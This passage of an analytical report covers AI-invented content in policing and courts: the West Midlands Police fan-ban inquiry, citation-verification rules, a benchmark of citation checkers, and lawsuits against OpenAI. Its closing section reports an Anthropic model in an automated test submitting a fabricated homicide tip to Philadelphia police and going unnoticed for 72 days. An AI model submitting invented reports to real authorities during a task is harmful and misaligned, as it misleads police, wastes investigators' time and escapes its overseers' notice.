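The people outside the force's planning team also missed the errors. Guildford had asked the national football policing unit for a peer review, and the unit supported the decision, but its review is dated October 21, two days before the written report. The advisory group asked for more justification, but the MPs criticised it for not questioning the answers it received when the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

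Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told MPs on December 1 that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence. At the same hearing he quoted from a Dutch inspectorate report that contradicted the intelligence. The MPs wrote that he had seemed to put defending Guildford ahead of holding him to account. Foster considered this criticism inaccurate and unfair, and objected that the committee had not let him respond before publishing it, according to notes of a February meeting included in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Accountability and Governance Board Agenda* (2026).

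Another mistake, a leak to the press, finally exposed the report. On November 23, The Sunday Times reported that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of it. Cooke treated the leak as serious because the police had failed to remove sensitive intelligence from the document before sharing it. If the report had stayed confidential, the West Ham match might well have gone unnoticed.

### The conduct investigations

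Cooke stressed that he inspects how well forces work and does not investigate individuals, which is the IOPC's job. The IOPC can receive a case from a police force or a commissioner, or take one up under its "power of initiative", as it did here on January 19. The same day, the force referred a senior officer and a staff member over the use of AI, and Foster's office referred Guildford.

After examining more than 600 pieces of evidence, the IOPC notified five people on August 26 that it was investigating their conduct, but named only one of them, Guildford. Gross misconduct is a breach of professional standards serious enough to justify dismissal, while misconduct is a lesser breach that usually leads to a warning at most.

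| Person | Level | Allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Craig Guildford, former chief constable | Gross misconduct | May have overseen the October 24 briefing without ensuring proper checks |
| Senior officer with a lead role in writing the briefing | Gross misconduct | Failed to ensure that it was accurate; may have misrepresented some information and mishandled sensitive intelligence |
| Staff member who researched the match | Gross misconduct | Took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings |
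| Senior officer with a role in planning | Misconduct | Oversaw the operation without enough diligence; showed a lack of impartiality towards Maccabi's fans |
| Another senior officer with a role in planning | Misconduct | Failings in overseeing the briefing; lacked balance in references to the fans |

These are allegations, and the IOPC had so far found only an "indication" that each person may have broken the standards. When its investigation ends, it decides whether anyone has a case to answer at a misconduct meeting or, in more serious cases, a hearing. A hearing decides whether the allegation is more likely true than not. Guildford has retired and can't be dismissed, but a hearing can still find that he would have been, which would bar him from returning to policing.

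Only one of the five allegations mentions AI, and it covers both the staff member's search and their alleged role in leaving the false information in circulation. Nobody is accused of inventing the match on purpose, whereas police suspected the Derbyshire officer of fabricating evidence with AI.

The IOPC has spread responsibility more widely than many American judges do. The person who ran the search, the officer who led the writing and the chief who may have overseen the result all face the most serious level of investigation. Judge Manasco spread responsibility in much the same way in *Johnson v. Dunn*. She finished within weeks because the lawyers had admitted what happened, while the IOPC took seven months just to decide whom to investigate and for what.

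### What changed afterwards

The force suspended its use of Copilot, according to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*. Scott Green, the acting chief constable, accepted Cooke's findings in full. Operation Strive, Green's plan to restore trust, includes antisemitism training for all staff and specialist oversight of every reported hate crime.

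In June 2026 the force's head of internal audit, Lynn Joyce (2026), wrote in *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26* that weak record keeping was a common cause of the failings auditors had found across the force. Joyce gave the force's rules on managing information the lowest of four ratings, but gave its controls as a whole the second highest. Her team had not audited the Maccabi operation.

None of the MPs' five recommendations dealt with AI. The MPs asked the force to rebuild trust and pay attention to detail, and the government to reconsider how advisory groups work and who sits on them. The government's reply of April 29, which the committee published under the same title, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), promised new guidance for these groups but declined for now to create a formal way to refer their most contentious decisions upwards. The government was also working on a special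 category for events of national significance. Better guidance could lead a group to question police claims more closely, whether the errors in them came from software or officers.

National guidance on police use of AI exists. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), pointed to an AI "Playbook" and "Covenant" from the National Police Chiefs' Council, and to work with the College of Policing on official professional practice. She was answering a question about trials of new AI systems. An intelligence manager who types a question into an office assistant isn't running a trial, and may not realise that they are using an AI system.

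Suspending Copilot does not solve that problem either, because ordinary search engines now display AI-written answers. When Bradley asked Guildford whether his officer had used Google's AI function, Guildford could only repeat what he had been told. A note of the source beside the fixture would have let him answer her, and would have given every officer who handled it since September a reason to check it.

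## 2026: rules that require checking and software that checks

The first American rules on AI in court filings mostly required filers to say whether they had used it. By 2026, several court systems instead asked whoever signed a filing to vouch for every source in it, whatever tool was used to find it. Software can do part of that checking, but it still misses some false citations and wrongly flags many real ones.

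### Florida and Texas

By spring 2026 several of Florida's judicial circuits had their own AI orders. The Seventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order* made lawyers and self-represented litigants disclose any use of generative AI on the face of the document and certify that they had checked the contents. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) replaced these orders with a single rule in *In re Amendments* (No. SC2026-0673), issued on May 28.

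Since June 15, anyone who signs a Florida court filing, lawyer or not, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." If that is untrue, a judge may, after hearing the signer's side, reprimand the signer, strike the document, dismiss the case, award costs or hold the signer in contempt. A companion order bars local courts from requiring their own AI disclosures or certificates, though they may still warn filers about hallucinations. The Eighteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026) withdrew that circuit's AI order within days. The Florida Supreme Court took public comments on the amendment until August 11, while the rule was already in force.

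Florida signers already vouched that a document had good grounds "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause on authorities has no such qualification. On a literal reading, a lawyer who checks carefully but misses one fake case has broken the rule, and the judge can consider that care only when choosing a sanction. The meaning of "accurately cited" is less clear. If a real case does not support the point it is cited for, a judge could treat the citation as inaccurate or merely as a bad argument.

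The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) is more specific. Under this June 26 proposal, a signer would represent that they had read the document and checked that it was accurate, "including that the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The version for appeals adds citations to the record (the evidence and papers from the trial court), so it would cover a lawyer who cited a sworn statement nobody had made. An official comment says the rule is not meant for disputes about how to interpret real authorities.

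A lawyer who checks nothing but happens to cite only real cases would violate the Texas clause, which concerns the checking, but comply with Florida's new clause, which concerns the result. Texas would also limit punishment more than Florida. Its judges would have to presume good faith and keep any sanction proportionate. Before using contempt, striking or dismissal, they would have to try milder sanctions or explain why those would not work.

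The Texas court expected its rule to take effect on October 1. The court's *Rules Advisories*, a list of orders through September 4, shows only the preliminary approval, and Demir still described the rule as a proposal in October. Demir also notes a pending proposal from California's state bar to add a duty to verify authorities to its rule on candour.

### Other courts

In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, adopted a rule much like one the Fifth Circuit had proposed and dropped. From January 2027, lawyers and self-represented litigants must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. The judges may fine anyone who breaks the rule, make them pay some of the opponent's legal fees, dismiss the appeal or treat the affected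 argument as abandoned, so a client could lose a sound argument because of the citation attached to it.

New York and Connecticut tie the duty to the use of AI. New York's Part 161 directs lawyers and parties who plan to use AI to understand its limits and keep fictitious authorities out of their submissions, according to the NY Daily Record (2026). Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut filers must independently verify the citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, or risk losing the case. That wording might not cover a lawyer who unknowingly copies an invented case from a colleague's old brief, though Florida's would.

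Some courts still require filers to disclose their use of AI. Since December 2025, Judge Nina Wang of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, in Denver, has required every filing to state whether anyone used generative AI to prepare it. Her *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) requires everyone who helped draft the filing to sign, including any junior lawyer who typed the prompt. A local rule published by Texas Courts requires filers to name the AI programs they used and swear, under penalty of perjury, that the document contains no misstatements of law.

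In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, has proposed disclosure of AI use mainly for evidence. According to Whittaker's *Court documents and AI*, the council's consultation closed on April 14, 2026, and its proposals would require a declaration essentially where AI has generated evidence that the court is asked to rely on. The key proposal, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI*, is that lawyers declare that AI did not generate the content of trial witness statements. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that the council's working group thought lawyers' existing duties might be enough for written arguments.

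This division makes sense. Anyone can look up a cited case, whoever or whatever suggested it, but a judge cannot check a witness's memory that way and so needs to know how the statement was produced. The weakness is the remit. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) considers rules for legal representatives, while most of the entries in Lee's British tracker involve people representing themselves. Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026) expected the final report later in the year.

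Some Canadian and Australian courts introduced such rules before 2026. Canada's Federal Court already required declarations when Ontario amended its civil rules in December 2024. Anyone who signs a factum (a written argument) in Ontario must now certify that they are satisfied every authority in it is authentic. In New South Wales, a Supreme Court practice note that took effect in February 2025 bars the use of generative AI to produce the content of witness statements. Under the same note, anyone who uses AI for written submissions must verify that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant, and may not rely entirely on an AI tool to do so.

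### Disclosure, certification or copies

A court that wants to keep invented cases out can ask filers to disclose AI use, certify their sources or hand the sources over.

| Requirement | What it catches | What it costs | Who bears most of the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | No errors directly; it tells readers where to look | A sentence per filing, and arguments over what counts as AI | Honest users, whose work may attract suspicion |
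| Certify the sources | Whatever the filer finds by checking, including errors that did not come from AI | The time needed to read every source | People without a legal database |
| File copies or links | Most fabricated authorities; it also makes quotations easier to compare | Finding and attaching every source | People citing decisions that are not free online |

Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* makes the lawyers' case against disclosing AI use. It argues that a chatbot's draft should be treated like an associate's. A partner who edits and signs an associate's draft has never had to tell the court which sentences the associate wrote, because the signature covers all of them. This argument is persuasive for legal citations. Disclosure also becomes less useful as AI spreads, since a judge learns little from a notice that appears on nearly every brief. Federal judge Gabriel Fuentes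 withdrew his AI order because he found it slightly burdensome and no longer necessary, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

Disclosure is more useful for evidence. The *General Court and Administration Local Rules* of California's Santa Clara County Superior Court require anyone who files AI-generated material to certify that it is accurate. Filers must also disclose AI-generated text, recordings or images in ex parte requests, where the other side may get little or no chance to respond.

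Certification takes time to carry out properly, but a lawyer who skips the reading can sign as casually as LoDuca signed his declaration in *Mata*. A self-represented litigant may want to check but be unable to. Liu and colleagues point out that commercial databases can cost up to $100 per query. They fear that rising penalties, without a reliable way to check, could lead people to give up AI altogether or make hiring a lawyer cheaper than using AI responsibly.

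Requiring copies forces the filer to find the source, and most fabricated authorities would be discovered at that point. But when Judge Castel demanded copies of the cases cited in *Mata*, the lawyers filed opinions that ChatGPT had written. A link to a public database is harder to fake. In *Ko v. Li*, a 2025 Ontario case, the judge clicked on the links in a lawyer's factum and reached an unrelated case and an error page.

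A rule requiring links to cited cases would suit Canada better than the United States. CanLII, a free Canadian database, has generally complete coverage of judgments since 2001, and Liu and colleagues quote an Ontario tribunal saying that a litigant need only do "a simple search on CanLII". Free American databases have gaps, so a strict rule would punish people for citing genuine but obscure cases. A fairer rule would require a free link where one exists and a copy of the case where it does not. Federal appeals courts already require a copy of any federal ruling that is not in a publicly accessible database.

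These requirements do little to catch a citation to a real case that does not support the claim. A copy of the case lets the opponent check it, but the error is caught only if someone reads the passage.

### How software checks a citation

The false quotation in the Take-Two lawsuit shows what an automated checker has to do.

1. It extracts the citation. Here that means the name *Chambers v. NASCO*, volume 501, page 32 and the year 1991, along with the quotation about courts' power "to police themselves" and the claim that it supports.
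2. It looks the citation up in a database and confirms that the name, volume and page belong to the same case. In this example they do.
3. It compares the quotation with the text of the decision. The quoted words are not there, so it should flag them.
4. It judges whether the decision supports the claim. *Chambers* does say that courts have inherent power to punish bad faith, so the claim is roughly right even though the quotation is false.

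A simple program can do the lookup and most of the comparison. Judging whether a source supports a claim takes a language model or a lawyer, because a real and relevant source can fail to support it in many ways. Taranukhin and Shwartz list several, including a ruling from the wrong jurisdiction, a rule that has since changed, and a dissent that the writer presents as binding law. A source can also support only a narrower claim than the one in the brief. Using one model to grade another is inexpensive, but Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that the grading models share the failings they are supposed to detect, and want experts to confirm the grades on high-risk claims.

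### Testing the checkers

Liu and colleagues built a test called LePhantomCite. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. They put errors into half of the excerpts by inventing volume or page numbers, swapping case names, changing the page cited for a specific point, replacing a word or two in quotations, and misstating what the case had decided. They also added the 300 hand-checked model answers about holdings from Dahl's task. The full set has 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them with an error.

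The researchers tested five models on 390 of the entries, with and without tools for searching case law and the web. With tools, each model worked as an agent, choosing its own next step, and had 30 steps per excerpt. It kept a running list that marked each citation, quotation and holding as correct, hallucinated or pending. The researchers also tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model inside Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

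| System | Errors found (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no tools | 58.2% | 36.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5, with tools | 84.4% | 40.8% | 55.0% |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 62.8% | 76.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with tools | 65.0% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with tools | 66.9% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, with tools | 55.1% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
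| Qwen3-8B, with tools | 41.1% | 12.0% | 18.6% |

The F1 score combines the other two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Opus has the best F1 score but missed more than a third of the errors. A court that is most concerned about missing a fake case might prefer GPT-5, despite its many false alarms.

With tools, every model except the smallest found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. GPT-5 also found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, while weaker models found only around half of such errors. GPT-5 had much more trouble with wrong page references, finding just 52.8%, although Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation remains the hardest error to detect. Better software would not entirely solve the page-reference problem, because free databases often lack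 the official page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

Some of the misses had more mundane causes. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts and looked up the same citation more than once in 39.7%. Half of the excerpts contained no more than two citations, whereas the longest brief in the collection had over 1,000. A tool that runs out of steps on short excerpts is not ready to check a full brief without supervision.

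False alarms came partly from gaps in the data. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free American legal database, did not find. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25%, confirmed 40 from other sources and left 33 undecided. A self-represented litigant using a cheap checker without a subscription to a legal database would therefore get many warnings about real cases.

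GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer models would probably score higher. The artificial errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. For instance, a word swapped for its synonym is subtler than most of the invented quotations that have reached judges, but a simple text comparison should catch it.

### A thousand citations

Suppose that 2% of the citations in a court's filings are false, and that a checker misses 15% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 citations, 20 are false. The checker catches 17 and misses three. It also flags 49 of the 980 good citations. The share of its flags that are right is

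$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.85}{0.02 \times 0.85 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 26\%$$

where p is the share of citations that are false, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate.

The software still saves a great deal of work. At five minutes per citation, a person can check the 66 flagged citations in five and a half hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. Only three of the 934 citations that pass are false, and those would probably be misrepresented authorities or wrong page numbers, which are harder to detect than invented cases.

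The tested systems fall short of this imaginary checker. If each flag in the benchmark concerned a separate citation, and the test entries had the same mix of errors as the full set, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 40% of the good citations and Opus about 6%. On the same 1,000 citations, GPT-5 would miss three false ones and raise about 390 false alarms, while Opus would miss seven and raise about 60. These are rough estimates, but they show why a court cannot use a score from a test full of errors to predict how much work a checker would create.

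Checking answers with a second model can reduce errors. In the test with missing holdings, Demir also tried accepting Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only when a cheap model from Perplexity agreed. Wrong holdings fell from 18.4% of the questions to 9.4%, for about 1% more in computing costs. But the share of questions that people would have had to review even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3% to 12.7%.

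Many law firms cannot send client documents to an outside service, so Demir trained a small model to imitate a commercial one. Training took about 90 minutes on a single workstation. The small model was almost as accurate as the commercial one (63.8% against 63.9%), but that is too low for anyone to rely on it without reading the cases.

### Should courts check every filing?

Running a checker on every filing would shift the first search away from opponents and clerks. It would help most where nobody else is likely to look, as in *Withers*, where both sides filed invented cases, or in criminal cases with overworked defence lawyers. A court should not let the software reject filings, though. With a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that a flawless brief with eleven citations gets at least one flag is

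$$1-0.95^{11} \approx 43\%$$

if the alarms are independent. Automatic rejection would turn away almost half of the honest filers, and those citing cases missing from free databases would suffer most.

It would be better to run the check before filing. A court's online filing system could show the flags privately to the filer, who could then correct the document or attach a copy of the disputed case. Self-represented litigants would get a free tool they now lack, and a lawyer who ignored a correct warning would have little excuse. Liu and colleagues suggest starting smaller, with software that flags errors in drafts or helps law clerks screen documents. They also propose using their benchmark to audit products before public agencies buy them.

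Under the Florida and Texas wording, the signer would still be responsible for anything the software missed. This is right, because the signer chose the source and can read it. But people would be tempted to treat a clean result as approval, and a judge who trusted it might put a fake case into an order. Demir mentions filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026. Their author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. People would probably trust a court's own checker even more than a publisher's.

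AI checking has had mixed results so far. It failed the California lawyer who ran drafts through several AI platforms, perhaps because a chatbot can review a text without looking anything up. Charlotin's software, however, caught errors in the Kansas case. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested also found more than ten mistakes that the researchers had not planted, all made by human lawyers in the original briefs.

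## Whether the makers of the tools are held responsible

ChatGPT generated the false citations in *Mata*, *Zhang v. Chen* and *Johnson v. Dunn*, but the courts penalised only lawyers and their firms, not OpenAI. Whether an AI company must pay for such errors was still unsettled in October 2026. The closest test is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit pending in federal court in Chicago on October 9. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, calls it one of the first cases about whether a company is liable for legal papers its chatbot wrote. *GPT, Esquire*, an article published by Georgetown University's law school, describes it similarly.

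At least one company has settled a US agency's complaint about an AI legal service, but the complaint concerned advertising, not invented legal authorities in a court filing. In 2024 DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 to settle the complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. The commission objected that the company had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer.

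### Nippon Life's suit

Graciela Dela Torre sued the insurer Nippon Life over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up all further claims. The insurer's complaint, Nippon Life (2026), alleges what happened next. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, and her lawyer told her she could not. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and the chatbot's answer was yes. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case.

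The judge refused in February 2025, writing that the woman's "second thoughts" were not a valid reason. She then added Nippon Life to a second lawsuit. By March 2026 she had filed 44 motions and similar papers in that lawsuit, plus 14 requests that the judge accept facts without proof.

One of Dela Torre's filings cited "Carr v. Gateway, Inc., 944 F. Supp. 2d 602". No decision has that name and citation, and the pages she gave belong to rulings about overtime pay and a denied promotion. When Nippon Life asked ChatGPT about the case, it gave the same volume, page and year. Nippon Life treats this as proof that ChatGPT invented the case. The match is good evidence but not conclusive, because a version of ChatGPT that searches the web might have found the citation in Dela Torre's filing.

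Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the legal process and practised law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. The punitive sum is 33 times the costs. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the actual loss are constitutional, which would probably limit this one to about $2.7 million.

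None of the three claims depends on the output being false. Nippon Life spent money answering dozens of filings in a dispute it had already settled, and it would have had to answer them even if every case they cited had been real. A win for Nippon Life could therefore make OpenAI liable for helping Dela Torre sue and still leave open who pays for a hallucination.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI first responded that Nippon Life's suit "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. In May 2026 it asked the judge to dismiss the case. OpenAI argues that the insurer should direct its complaint at people who misuse the chatbot, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

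The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* quotes OpenAI as saying that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT to do so. OpenAI also pointed out that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice.

The argument that users agreed to OpenAI's terms is weak against Nippon Life, which never agreed to them. The terms might defeat a claim by a lawyer who filed cases from ChatGPT without reading them, but they do not bind the lawyer's client or opponent. Nippon Life also tries to use the terms against OpenAI. According to its complaint, OpenAI did not prohibit tailored legal advice until October 29, 2025, although it had long known that people used ChatGPT for legal help. But a careful company might add such a restriction after learning of a problem, and federal evidence rules generally do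 not allow later precautions as proof of earlier fault.

The main dispute is whether OpenAI knew of the settlement and meant Dela Torre to break it. Nippon Life must show both to prove that OpenAI wrongly interfered. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot know or intend anything. According to Kalish, Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model, monitors chats and is responsible for its product. The insurer also cites OpenAI's statement that AI agents that broke into another company's systems were "hyperfocused" on a goal.

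Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while calling it a word predictor. But the two positions are compatible, since a legal textbook also helps people without containing anything about their particular contracts. The comparison works less well for a motion written for one person who had described her settlement. Nippon Life still has to show that OpenAI itself knew about that settlement, and this claim looks weak because employees would not ordinarily learn of the settlement through automated monitoring for abuse.

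The licensing claim may be stronger. Kalish writes that if a friend without a licence had given Dela Torre the same help, the case would be "open-and-shut". But the insurer relied on a mid-1800s law written for unlicensed individuals, and a 1917 law against corporations providing legal services seems to fit better. Accuracy would not matter under either law, because even correct advice requires a licence. An order against OpenAI would take ChatGPT's legal help away from everyone in Illinois, including people who check its output.

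### Other ways to sue

Product liability works best when a product injures somebody. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor's claim that dangerous medical advice from ChatGPT delayed treatment until a massive pulmonary embolism. A fabricated citation usually costs its victims only money, and most American states do not let people recover purely financial losses through product liability or ordinary negligence. Illinois has an exception for businesses that carelessly supply false information to guide others in their dealings. A company selling legal research fits that exception better than one selling a general chatbot. Someone jailed because of a false police report has lost more than money, so the rule would be less of an obstacle to suing.

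In a negligence case, the maker must have failed to take reasonable care. One well-known test, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, is whether a precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

$$B < P \times L$$

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Take the 6.57% hallucination rate for GPT-5.1's citations, and suppose that one in a hundred of the false ones reaches a court unchecked and costs the other side $1,000, and that looking up a citation before displaying it costs 5 cents. The expected loss per citation is then

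$$0.0657 \times 0.01 \times \$1{,}000 \approx \$0.66$$

On these figures, which are made up apart from the error rate, the lookup would be worth doing even at 13 times the price. The calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms and the errors a lookup would miss.

A careless AI maker can still argue that the lawyer's failure to check the output broke the chain of causation between its error and the harm. Courts usually accept this argument only if the lawyer's failure was unforeseeable. OpenAI uses a similar defence in a very different case, over a mass shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not foresee lawyers leaving citations unchecked, because courts have been ruling on such failures for more than three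 years.

Judges might still treat the lawyer's duty as decisive. Drug makers can generally rely on an adequate warning to the doctor, who decides on the patient's behalf, and AI companies could argue that lawyers play the same role. That argument would not cover someone like Dela Torre, who no longer had a lawyer. In Illinois, people who are more than half to blame for their own loss recover nothing in a negligence case. That rule would probably bar a claim by a lawyer who cited cases without reading them, but not a claim by the client.

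Warnings have helped OpenAI in court. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued the company for defamation after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge rejected his claim in 2025. The journalist who received the output had seen OpenAI's warnings, found that the statement was false and never published it. The case was easier for OpenAI than one about a filed brief would be, because nobody had relied on the error.

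Companies that promise accuracy run a greater risk of being held responsible. LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" slogan could be literally true of a tool that links to a real case but misstates what it decided. Regulators and courts usually ask how a reasonable buyer would understand an advertisement, and a buyer could take this one to mean that the answers are reliable. The company could reply that lawyers know they must read the cases.

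### Who pays the vendor

Police departments choose and pay for report-writing software, but its errors harm the people accused in the reports. The ACLU argued in August 2026 that police vendors have an interest in the content of the reports. Axon, for example, makes Tasers as well as Draft One, so a report on a death after a Taser shock could become evidence about the safety of Axon's own product. Axon's chief executive advises caution for shootings by officers, and the same caution would make sense for those deaths.

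Axon's conflict of interest does not prove that its software slants reports. The company also has a commercial reason to want accurate reports, since prosecutors can refuse AI-drafted ones, as King County's did. Running recordings of incidents with and without a Taser through Draft One and comparing the drafts with the footage would be a fair test for slant.

Axon's safeguards all make the officer responsible for the final text. If Draft One's original draft is gone, someone suing over an invented threat would struggle to prove that the software, rather than the officer, wrote it. California requires police to keep the first draft, which could make Axon easier to sue.

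Customers can also act without going to court. The IOPC cannot discipline Microsoft over the invented football match, but West Midlands Police could stop using Copilot. Public bodies buying AI software could tie payment to quality, as Deloitte's Australian contract did.

### A tip from nobody

On July 18, 2026, Philadelphia police received a tip about an unsolved murder through their website. It came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that its maker, Anthropic, was using in an automated test. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the tip began, "I may have information regarding this case." It then claimed a sighting of someone "matching the description" near the street named on the web page, which contained no description of a suspect.

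Anthropic, not a police employee, had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The company had barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic was both the maker and the user of the model, so it could not blame a customer for failing to check the output.

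The police website flagged the tip as spam, and homicide detectives never received it. Officials did not explain why, so it is hard to know whether a similar tip would get through. Detectives would probably not have arrested anyone over a message that named nobody, but they might have wasted time looking for a witness who did not exist.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. It notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said the company must strengthen its safeguards. Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives.

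On October 9 Anthropic published an account of this and other incidents, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company called their real-world impact "minimal" and said it had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. That should prevent a repeat in those tests, but it does not restrict what customers' own AI agents submit.

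This tip's effect can fairly be called "minimal", though Anthropic did not know about the tip for 72 days. The law offers little remedy, even though it is clear who was responsible. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to offer police information about a crime while knowing that one has none, but apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. A negligence claim would have almost no loss to recover.

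A duty to verify would not have helped the police trace the tip, because only Anthropic's records showed where it came from. A legal deadline for reporting such incidents could have shortened the nine days between the discovery and the call to Philadelphia. Anthropic would have had to monitor its own tests more closely to shorten the 72 days before the discovery.
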